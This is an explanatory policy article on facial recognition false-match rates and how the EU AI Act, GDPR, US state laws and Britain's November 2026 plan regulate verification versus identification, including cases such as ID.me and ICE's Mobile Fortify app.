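British police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, or about 215,600, returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article on a vendor's website. POST gives 252,798 searches for 2024. The published figures do not include how many of the possible matches were right, how many wrong candidates an operator discarded, or how many people police questioned or arrested by mistake. If officers acted against the wrong person in one of every thousand searches that returned a possible match, that would be about 216 people a year.

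CaraComp reports that inspectors found police were not always logging their searches, so the records needed to find false matches are incomplete. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that people could become suspects without realising why.

Live cameras produce better figures on false matches than searches of CCTV stills do, because the person is present when the alert sounds. Officers usually find out within minutes whether they have the right person, so the Metropolitan Police can report ten false alerts out of 2,077. Bot Mutiny reports that a police trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, led to 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, though a civil liberties group disputed how the police had calculated the error rate.

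The number of known wrongful arrests in the United States has risen with each count. *Peepers & Pixels* gave at least seven in March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gave at least nine a year later, and another 2026 count, cited in the line-up study, gave more than a dozen. In these cases, the accused person learned that the police had used face recognition, and then a lawyer or reporter took an interest. A suspect who pleaded guilty to a minor charge, or whom detectives investigated and dropped, would not be counted, so the true number is almost certainly higher, by an unknown amount.

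The cases do not show how risky a search is either, because US police do not publish a total number of searches. They also do not show whether the people arrested would have been safer without the technology. Witnesses and detectives accuse the wrong person without software too, and a search may clear a suspect by finding somebody else. A fair comparison would need the share of wrong arrests among cases solved with face searches and among similar cases solved without them. Some opponents would not be swayed by that comparison, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers police use too dangerous even if the software is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

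False matches in verification are missing from the statistics too, since an impostor who gets through has no reason to complain. The gate's owner can estimate their number by sending testers through with other people's passports. Police could test their searches in a similar way. White and colleagues suggested slipping known matches into reviewers' candidate lists. A force could also slip searches for people it knows are not in the database in among real ones, then count how often reviewers wrongly confirm a match.

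## How laws separate verification from identification

Under British police guidance, two people should examine a possible match before officers act on it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes a similar check a legal duty, but only for software that identifies people without their active involvement. The duty does not apply to a passport gate running the same model. Data protection law covers both kinds of system. Until July 2026, Virginia regulated the algorithm as well as its use, and let its police use only software that had done well in NIST's tests.

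### What the AI Act treats as identification

Most of the Act's duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by a law firm, reproduces the Act's current text. The provider is the company or body that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are evidence of the intended purpose. Two products built on one model can therefore fall under different rules if their manuals describe different jobs.

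The EU AI Act defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one check of someone's biometric data against data they provided earlier. Biometric identification compares a person's data with a database to establish who they are. A remote biometric identification system identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance".

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. The list includes remote identification but not systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A separate entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents.

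So the legal line does not run exactly between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. An office door that opens for any employee's face searches a gallery, but employees walk up to it on purpose. On a plain reading of the definitions, the uses from earlier sections fall as follows:

| Use | Matching | Does the person take an active part? | Remote identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | 1:1 | Yes | No |
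| Passport gate | 1:1 | Yes | No |
| Office door that opens for any employee | 1:N | Yes | Probably not |
| Boarding a flight without a boarding pass | 1:N | Yes | Probably not |
| Casino camera looking for banned gamblers | 1:N | No | Yes |
| Police camera in the street | 1:N | No | Yes, "real-time" |
| CCTV still searched against custody photographs | 1:N | No | Yes, "post-remote" |

This line roughly follows the base rate, since people who step up to a camera to be recognised are nearly always in the gallery, but it doesn't depend on gallery size. If a payment company let shoppers pay by face and searched 10 million customers each time, a shopper without an account would match ten customers on average at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million. The system would still probably not count as remote.

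According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, the Act leaves out verification because it is likely to have a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's data without their involvement. One recital, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the exclusion to systems that confirm a claimed identity. Another bases the high-risk label for remote identification on the danger of biased results, especially with respect to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. None of this reasoning relies on the number of comparisons per search.

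The exclusion also requires verification to be the sole purpose. If a border gate compared each traveller with their passport photo and then searched a list of wanted people, its operator could not rely on the exclusion for the search.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices in February 2025. Under these guidelines, whether identification is remote depends on whether people take part actively and knowingly. A person who stops and looks into a lens to open a door clearly takes part, but passers-by would hardly count as taking part because of a warning sign beside a street camera. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems belong on the high-risk list, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions.

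### Live police cameras

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in serious crimes. These crimes must be on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

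Even then, a country must pass a law allowing such use. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once but must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. They may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the people they are specifically looking for, and must limit the time, area and people concerned.

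These conditions limit who can be in the gallery, but not how many people it can hold. British forces, which the Act does not bind, use the cameras to check on registered sex offenders, among others. An EU force could not put someone on a live watchlist for shoplifting, or just because a court had imposed conditions on them. The base rate might rise if only the most actively sought people remained, but Article 5 does not require a force to show that the rate has risen.

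Another prohibition bars anyone from supplying or using an AI system that builds or expands a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. It applies whatever the operator then does with the database.

Article 5's restriction on live cameras covers law enforcement only. A supermarket that runs a live watchlist for its own purposes is using a high-risk system, which the Act permits under conditions. Data protection law is the main restriction on the supermarket today.

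### Searches after the event

A detective who searches custody photographs with a CCTV still is using what the Act calls post-remote identification, which is high-risk but not prohibited. When police use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to get authorisation from a court or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours.

A large exception lets police identify a potential suspect for the first time without authorisation, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, which used a still from a shop's video, would probably qualify. These first searches have the least other evidence behind them, so their false matches are the hardest to recognise. Police still may not search without any link to an offence, a proceeding, a genuine threat of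 crime or a specific missing person. Nor may they make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the search result alone.

Under Article 14, the deployer of any remote identification system may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because there is evidence that a label from a colleague sways reviewers as much as one from a computer. A force would not get the full benefit of the second check if that reviewer could see the first one's answer.

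EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the second check where they consider the requirement disproportionate. Police could then skip a check that shops must still make, even though a mistaken police match can lead to an arrest.

The Act also requires remote identification systems to log when each use took place, the database searched, the image that produced a match and the people who checked the result. British inspectors found that police did not always log their searches, so this would be an improvement. But the logs do not have to record whether the match was correct, and without that nobody can calculate the share of matches that are wrong.

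Providers must test high-risk systems and declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also give performance figures for the groups on which the system is meant to be used. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum false positive identification rate (FPIR) and no limit on the performance gap between groups.

### The 2026 delay

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the date for Annex III systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess systems as reasons for the delay.

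| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live police identification in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping | 2 February 2025 |
| Check by two people, logs, declared accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorisation for targeted police searches after the event | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

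The delay affects remote identification unevenly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an unofficial website about the Act, notes that the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, so the restrictions on live cameras stand. The Act's main protections for retrospective searches, which British police make about 290,000 times a year, are still a year away. Many systems already on the market by December 2027 will also be exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, though the Act sets a later deadline for those that public authorities use.

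### When a deployer changes the purpose

Suppose a firm buys software that compares each employee's face with the photograph on their badge. The vendor sells it for verification only, so it isn't classed as high-risk. A year later, the firm's security manager connects the software to the lobby cameras and uses it to check every visitor against a list of 2,000 people barred from the building.

The firm has turned a verification system into a remote identification system without changing the model. Under Article 25, a deployer that does this is treated as the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, the firm would have the same duties as a vendor of police software, including managing risks, testing, writing technical documentation, having the system's conformity assessed and registering it. The original vendor would have to give the firm information and technical help, unless it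 had clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

This rule covers a change of task, but it is harder to apply to a change of scale. Suppose the software was always high-risk, and a customer's watchlist grows from 2,000 people to 200,000. At an FMR of 1 in a million, the FPIR would rise from 0.2% to 18%. The Act defines intended purpose to include the "conditions of use" that the provider specifies, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If the new watchlist exceeded a maximum gallery size set by the vendor, the customer would be in breach. If the vendor had set no maximum, the customer might not have broken any rule on intended purpose, even though false matches had grown a hundredfold.

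The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A vendor of high-risk search software could reasonably be expected to foresee customers using larger galleries and looser thresholds. But the high-risk duties don't cover verification software, so they don't require its vendor to consider what happens when a customer starts searching with it.

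### Rules that follow the data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies. Despite the word "identifying", this covers verification. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that "confirm" someone's identity, and one of its recitals mentions authentication. A photograph counts as biometric data only when software turns it into a template to recognise someone, a step that verification and identification share.

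The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so a bank that checks customers' faces falls under Article 9 of the GDPR even though its system is not high-risk under the Act. In practice, which exception to Article 9 an operator can use depends on the task. A customer can explicitly consent to a face check if the choice is free, which usually means that the bank offers another way to log in. A passer-by cannot consent to a search that happens before they notice the camera, so the operator needs another ground, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. Police in the EU follow a separate directive, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

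Article 9 also made bias harder to measure, because comparing false match rates by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, which is protected. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Omnibus extended this legal basis to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A police force could rely on it to test its own cameras, and a bank to test its face check, if the test is strictly necessary.

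The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 makes even less distinction between verification and identification. A private company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, explain why and for how long, and get a written release. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, calls it one of the strictest such laws in the United States, partly because individuals can sue. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, without showing any other harm.

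Companies have paid settlements over both kinds of matching. In 2020 Jumio, whose software compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, agreed to pay $7 million. Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that searched the templates of other users to suggest whom to tag in a user's photographs. The sums differ more because of the number of people affected than because of the risk of a false match, which the law does not consider.

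For a time, the Illinois law could create more liability for one-to-one checks than for one-to-many searches. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled that a company violated the law each time it scanned someone without consent. An employee who logged in by fingerprint twice a day could accumulate hundreds of claims a year, while a person whose face a company searched for once had only one. The legislature changed the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person for repeated scans of the same kind.

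The Illinois law does not apply to state and local government, so it would not cover a police search of custody photographs. It also gives people no remedy for a wrong match alone. A company with signed releases from everyone could run an inaccurate search without breaching the law, although a consumer regulator might still object, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Rite Aid.

### Virginia's 98%

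The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 US states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on face recognition in December 2025. Many of these laws restrict the purpose of a search. According to ID Tech Wire, Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police use, and Maryland limits police use to serious crimes. Virginia also requires a test of the algorithm.

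In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it, according to the nonprofit Virginia Public Access Project (2021). A year later the legislature passed an act authorising its use. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described the state as the first to require NIST evaluation of police face recognition.

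The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required police algorithms to have shown "at least 98 percent true positives" in a NIST report, on one or more sets of photographs relevant to the intended use. They also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The code defined facial recognition technology as comparing faces "for the purpose of identification", so the task determined whether the requirement applied, even though the test evaluated the algorithm.

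Summaries of the rule often changed its meaning. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for police and prosecutors, described a score of 98% "across all demographic groups", although the act required that score in only one relevant dataset and set no numerical limit on differences between groups. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported a maximum error rate of 2%, which is true only of misses. A true positive rate of 98% means that the software misses 2% of the people it should recognise, but it doesn't limit how many strangers the software matches.

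Suppose police search for 1,000 people, 500 of whom are in the gallery, with two algorithms that each find 490 of those 500. The first has an FPIR of 0.3% and wrongly returns a match for one or two of the 500 people who are not in the gallery. The second has an FPIR of 30% and wrongly returns a match for 150 of them. Among searches that produce a match, about 0.3% are wrong with the first algorithm and 23% with the second. Yet both algorithms score 98%, and a program that declared a match every time would score 100%.

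The state's purchasing office set out how to apply the rule in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025). An algorithm could qualify with 98% true positives on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test, or on at least three in its one-to-many test. The directive labels the one-to-many results "R=1, T=0", meaning that the right person came first in the candidate list and the threshold was zero. Results at that setting don't measure false positives, because every search returns somebody.

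The software that British police used for the Police National Database would probably have passed such a test. Without a threshold, it ranked the right person first in 99.9% of the National Physical Laboratory's searches for enrolled people. But at a threshold of 0.80, it produced false positives roughly 100 times as often for Black volunteers as for white ones.

The one-to-one route limited false matches to a fixed rate, often 1 in a million, but that limit applied only to each comparison, and Virginia's police were buying software for searches, which make many comparisons. The approved list also included an algorithm from Clearview AI, whose own gallery holds billions of photographs taken from the web. The state approved the algorithm regardless of the size of the gallery it would search.

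The Virginia State Police relied on the same kind of evidence. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that its system compares an unknown person's image with mugshots from arrests, which is a one-to-many search. In its annual report, the agency cited NIST's one-to-one test as the system's quality assurance and said that routine maintenance updates the algorithm automatically (Virginia State Police, 2024). An update can change the error rates, and under the 2025 directive, police had to confirm with the vendor that they were running the approved version.

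In Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, says that algorithms with relatively high accuracy in testing can still have much higher false positive rates for Black men than for white men. Virginia's clause on "minimal performance variations" could have covered this gap, but neither the code nor the directive defined "minimal" or specified which error to compare.

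The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, suggests a broader set of tests: technology tests, which measure an algorithm as NIST does; scenario tests, which simulate a use; and operational tests, which measure a system where it is deployed. It advises states to require good NIST results for the groups present in real use, and an operational test at least once a year. Washington State's 2020 law comes closer to this. It covers government agencies' use of face recognition for both verification and identification. Agencies must test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, and must report its rate of false matches and how they will deal with error rates above 1%. The law does not specify whether the 1% applies to comparisons or searches. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, a search of 10,000 people would have an FPIR of 9.5%,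 so the same software could be far below or far above 1% depending on which is counted.

Virginia's 98% accuracy requirement for police facial recognition expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that campus police are again under the 2021 rule, which bans them from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it. That rule never covered the State Police, so neither the ban nor the accuracy requirement now seems to apply to them.

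### Britain's plan of November 2026

Britain left the EU before the AI Act was passed and has no equivalent law. Police there rely on data protection law, human rights law and their common-law powers, which the government describes as a patchwork. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) set out a plan to replace this patchwork.

The government intends to create an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. The watchdog would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government would consult the watchdog when writing a statutory code of practice for police. Independent testers would have to check for age, sex or race bias in any technology that police use. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses that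 use face recognition against crime.

A specific law would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that forces use the technology only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. This is close to a rule about the base rate, which few of the other laws address. But with nearly 17,000 people on a watchlist, an officer could believe that one of them might be present in almost any busy part of London. A rule based on how many listed people officers expect to be present would do more to raise the share of correct alerts.

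The requirement makes sense only for live cameras, because a detective with a CCTV still is not choosing an area. The watchdog, the police code and the bias tests would also apply to retrospective searches, but the Home Office announced no comparable condition for starting one. It said a new retrospective algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027, had proved "highly accurate and without bias" in independent tests. If this is the Idemia software the government bought, the claim goes further than the National Physical Laboratory's results, which showed some differences between groups at lower thresholds.

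The plan does not mention verification. Passport gates, banks' face checks and phone locks would remain under data protection law. A company that used face recognition for purposes unrelated to crime, such as opening its office doors, would apparently remain under it too. The announcement gave no date for the legislation.

### What triggers each law

| Law | What triggers its duties | Gallery size | Match threshold | Error rates by group |
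|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Intended purpose of identifying people who take no active part | No limit; logs must record the database searched | No rule | Provider reports them where appropriate; no maximum gap |
| EU AI Act, live police cameras (since February 2025) | Real-time identification by police in public places | Limits who can be on the list, not how many | No rule | No rule in Article 5 |
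| GDPR, Article 9 | Processing biometric data to identify someone or confirm who they are | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A private company's collection of face geometry | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Virginia's act of 2022 (expired July 2026) | Police use for identification | No rule | No rule; the state accepted results at a threshold of zero | "Minimal" variation, without a number |
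| Washington State's law of 2020 | A government agency's use for identification or verification | No rule, but requires operational tests for some decisions | No rule | Agencies report likely effects on protected groups |
| British plan of November 2026 | Police use, and private use against crime | Not announced | Not announced | Independent tests for bias by age, sex and race |

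## Should rules follow the task or the capability?

The AI Act's main duties for face recognition depend on the job the provider supplies the system to do. Under Virginia's expired law, the algorithm's test results also mattered. A legislator choosing between these approaches has to decide whether the danger lies in how an operator uses a model or in what the model can do for anyone who has it.

### The argument for the task

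The case for regulating tasks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from false matches depends on the operating conditions and on what people do after a match, so the model alone does not determine it.
2. Legal categories such as verification and remote identification track those conditions and consequences.
3. Legal duties should therefore follow the task.

The invented model shows why the first premise is attractive. At the passport gate it admitted about one impostor for every 10 billion travellers, while at the street camera 99% of its alerts were wrong. Legislators can't write a separate law for every gallery and threshold, but they can see that travellers at a gate are nearly always who they claim to be and that passers-by are hardly ever on a watchlist. The legal category then serves as a proxy for numbers that the law doesn't mention.

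Scholars make the same argument about AI in general. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) recommends that lawmakers target the riskiest activities instead of trying to define AI, and quotes a remark that roads need rules against unsafe driving whether or not a car counts as a robot. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

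Regulating the task also avoids restricting harmless uses. A law covering all software that can search for faces would apply to most modern face recognition models, including those used only to check staff badges.

### Harm from correct matches

Another argument for restricting searches applies even when they make no errors. To find one wanted person in a crowd, the system has to make a template of every face in view. If the gallery covers enough of the population, whoever runs the system can learn who went to a demonstration, a clinic or a mosque. People who expect this may stay away. More accurate software makes this problem worse because it correctly identifies more people. A single one-to-one check cannot identify a stranger this way because it needs a claimed identity.

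Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a face and search government databases for it. In a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition cited videos of ICE agents aiming their phones at protesters and warned that the agency might be identifying people for exercising their right to free speech. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents had pulled up images while detaining both protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants.

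In July 2026, three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies. According to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026), they say the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border and airport checks. If they are right, any face match was correct, and the harm came from identifying them correctly.

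These are allegations, and the wider effect on protest is hard to measure because nobody counts the people who stayed at home. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch finding that people in Minnesota sheltered indoors for weeks during an enforcement campaign early in the year. But Human Rights Watch blamed this on the agents' use of force, so the example doesn't isolate the app's effect.

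How long an operator keeps the photographs also matters. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot decline a scan and that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. An operator that deleted every photograph that produced no match would threaten privacy less, although the people it scanned would have to trust that it had done so.

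Verification can also leave a record of people's movements, since a border gate logs when and where each traveller crossed. But those travellers know they have passed a checkpoint. The privacy argument therefore supports the AI Act's focus on people who take no active part, even if the model never makes a mistake.

### What the model adds to the harm

A task-based law can leave verification software unregulated only if the model's faults do little harm in verification. Unequal false match rates are one such fault, and they are present in every use of the model.

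The Innovatrics algorithm in Grother's 2026 talk falsely matched 1 in 1,600 pairs of young Vietnamese men and 1 in 24,000 pairs of young Polish men. Suppose a bank used it at the same threshold, with its customers' consent, to compare each face with one stored photo. If thieves attacked 10,000 accounts in each group, always sending a man of the same origin and age as the customer, they would get into an average of about six accounts in the Vietnamese group and 0.4 in the Polish group.

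Politicians have tended to see the risk of face recognition as a problem with one-to-many searches. In a letter to the identity company ID.me, the House Oversight Committee (2022) and a second congressional committee cited studies in which one-to-many systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American or Asian women than white men. NIST's 2019 study had found gaps of that size in one-to-one comparisons, which ID.me had presented as the harmless kind of matching.

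Defenders of task-based rules can rightly reply that unequal false match rates matter only when impostors turn up. Few do at a passport gate, so the exemption for passport gates is reasonable. The argument is weaker for banks and benefit agencies, which attract organised fraud. Conditions of use do matter a great deal, but they don't justify exempting all verification from tests for unequal error rates.

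### Searches in disguise

The second premise, that legal categories track the conditions, is doubtful because "one-to-many" covers searches of very different sizes. A boarding gate searches a gallery of 420 passengers. The Police National Database holds some 19 million custody photographs, about 45,000 times as many. The AI Act separates these two uses because passengers step up to the camera and suspects don't. But participation is a poor guide to gallery size, as in the earlier example of paying by face among 10 million customers.

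A verification system, which takes a photograph and a claimed identity and answers yes or no, can easily be used to search. An operator who submits the same photograph with every customer number in turn gets a list of everyone who matches. A programmer can write that loop in a few minutes. How much this matters depends on where the templates are stored. A phone that holds only its owner's template can't search for anybody else, but a bank's server holds templates for all its customers.

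#### ID.me's correction

ID.me verifies identities for US government agencies, including for unemployment benefits. On 24 January 2022, ID.me (2022) said it did not use one-to-many face recognition, which it called "more complex and problematic", and compared its one-to-one check to unlocking a phone with a selfie. Two days later its chief executive, Blake Hall, said the company did run a one-to-many search once for each person, at enrollment.

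CyberScoop's *ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn’t use powerful facial recognition tech* quoted an engineer who had warned colleagues that "we can't keep doing one thing and saying another". In the engineer's view, ID.me could either switch off its one-to-many search and lose a tool against fraud, or change its public statement. The search ran on Amazon's Rekognition software, which ID.me had not listed among its face recognition suppliers.

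ID.me had a good reason to search for an applicant's face among those of other applicants. A one-to-one check compares a face with the document that the applicant supplies, so a fraudster with fifty forged documents, each bearing his own photograph, passes it fifty times. Only a comparison with other applicants reveals that he is the same person. A service described as verification may therefore need a one-to-many search to do its job properly. Later log-ins used only one-to-one matching, according to Biometric Update's *ID.me founder defends claims, growing use of its biometric verification*.

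ID.me said 20.9 million accounts had been through this check and that the check would have flagged about 8 in 10,000 attempts for review. At one attempt per account, that is roughly 16,700 reviews. Hall said the search did not block legitimate users. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how being on the company's list could not cause someone problems.

The company did not publish the gallery size, the threshold or the share of flags that were wrong. If it had searched 20 million faces by plain comparison, a flag rate of 8 in 10,000 would require a false match rate below 1 in 25 billion. It seems more likely that the company searched a much smaller gallery or used software that adjusts its scores.

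The committees wrote in their letter that, according to experts, "duplicate face detection" and one-to-many matching have the same technical definition. A law that relied on a supplier's name for a feature would not have covered the search. The EU definitions are based on function, but they also leave it unclear whether this search counts as remote. Applicants take an active part by uploading a selfie, which suggests that it does not. Yet in its guidelines the European Commission expects people to take part knowingly, and anyone who had read ID.me's statement would have thought that no search took place.

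#### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify performs identification, because an officer needs no name or document to start from, but DHS describes it in the language of verification. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app's purpose as "confirming individuals' identities in the field", though it lists the output as a set of "possible matches" with biographical details.

ICE's Mobile Fortify app sends each photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported in 2025 that this system ordinarily handles photographs of people entering or leaving the country. ICE used it to identify people on the street without building a new model or, apparently, a new gallery. According to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a fact sheet by Just Futures Law, a group that opposes its use, the app had been used over 100,000 times by February 2026.

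The way officers act on a match has changed as well. At a border desk, an officer can compare the result with a passport. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. Yet during a 2025 raid in Oregon, the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. According to EPIC's letter, the most recent known DHS policy did not allow enforcement based on a face match alone.

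ICE also plans a version of the app for local police. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a privacy document under which officers from more than 1,000 agencies could search over 250 million records. The app would return either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for contacting ICE. Holding the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.3% in a plain search of that size would require an FMR of about 1 in 83 billion.

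The table compares the four searches at the invented model's FMR of 1 in a million, although real operators of large galleries use stricter thresholds.

| | Gallery | Average false matches per unenrolled person | Does the person usually have a genuine match? | Result of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding a flight | 420 | 0.0004 | Yes | The wrong person boards |
| ID.me's enrolment check | Undisclosed | Unknown | No | An honest applicant faces a fraud review |
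| Police National Database | 19 million | 19 | Sometimes | A stranger may become a suspect |
| Mobile Fortify, local police version | Over 250 million | Over 250 | Officer does not know | Possible detention |

Legal categories that depend on whether people come forward to be recognised reflect one important condition, the base rate, but they reflect gallery size and threshold poorly. They fail altogether if an agency can choose its own label. For example, Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that ICE justified using the app with a 2019 privacy assessment of a database about people it already knew, although the app scans strangers.

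### The argument for capability

Those cases are the best evidence for the opposing argument, which also proceeds in steps:

1. The same model makes the templates for verification and for identification.
2. Turning a verification system into a search is cheap, and outsiders may not notice.
3. A test before release covers every later use, including uses that nobody declares.
4. Legal duties should therefore attach to the model, whatever its supplier says it is for.

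NEC, the Japanese company behind Mobile Fortify's matching software, states on its *Smart Access* page that all its products for one-to-one and one-to-many matching are based on one biometric algorithm. CBP's systems also do both kinds of matching, according to the department inventory cited in Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

The expensive part of a search is collecting the photographs, and governments already hold them for passports, visas and driving licences. An ID.me engineer wrote about the one-to-many search as a feature the company could turn off.

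Early testing matters because most operators are poorly placed to test the software themselves. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid never checked its system's accuracy. British police could search their national database by face from 2013, but ministers didn't hear about the software's bias until 2024. A laboratory test of each version before sale could have found the gap in error rates between Black and white people years earlier. Requiring developers to test also puts the duty on the only party that can retrain the model to fix the fault.

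In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe accepts many of their points about AI but argues that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule against either is a mistake. Unequal false match rates are a good example of a fault to fix in the model. Using face recognition at a demonstration is a deployment problem that retraining won't solve.

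### What a model test cannot settle

A test of the model alone can't determine the gallery, threshold or base rate it will be used with. Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app is new* cites the National Physical Laboratory's London test of NEC's software, which found a false match rate of 1 in 6,000 searches at one threshold, with 10,000 photographs on file. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of records, a search of 250 million records would produce about four. The test shows that NEC's software can be good enough for a small watchlist, but the result is nearly useless as a guide to Mobile Fortify.

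The plain formula may be wrong for this software too, since NEC's search algorithms were among those whose false positive identification rate barely grew with gallery size in NIST's 2019 tests. Applying the formula to such a model's one-to-one test results would overstate the false positives in a large search, possibly by a wide margin.

A model test also doesn't cover whom officers choose to scan. Gurmu and colleagues argue that ICE's face scans affect racial groups unequally. If officers stop Black people more often, Black people will get more of the false matches even if the model's error rates are equal across races.

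Capability is a poor trigger for rules against false matches, because a more capable face recognition model makes fewer of them at the same miss rate. Lawmakers who worry about the most powerful AI systems assume that danger grows with ability, but a law that imposed duties only on strong models would exempt the ones most likely to get the wrong person accused. A minimum accuracy standard, which Virginia tried, makes more sense against that risk. Capability does increase the threat to privacy, but so many models can now search millions of faces that a capability threshold would hardly distinguish between them.

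The difference between one search and another is often the data. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) criticise AI policy for concentrating on large models and neglecting the data that people use with them. They argue that a relatively small model can match a large one when it has the right dataset. They discuss AI in general, but a face recognition gallery is an extreme case, because an ordinary model with a billion named photographs threatens anonymity far more than the world's best model with fifty.

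### Why the EU treats general-purpose models differently

The AI Act does attach duties to capability in one area, general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It defines these models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and their providers have duties whatever customers do with them. The duties increase for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. One of the extra duties, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models.

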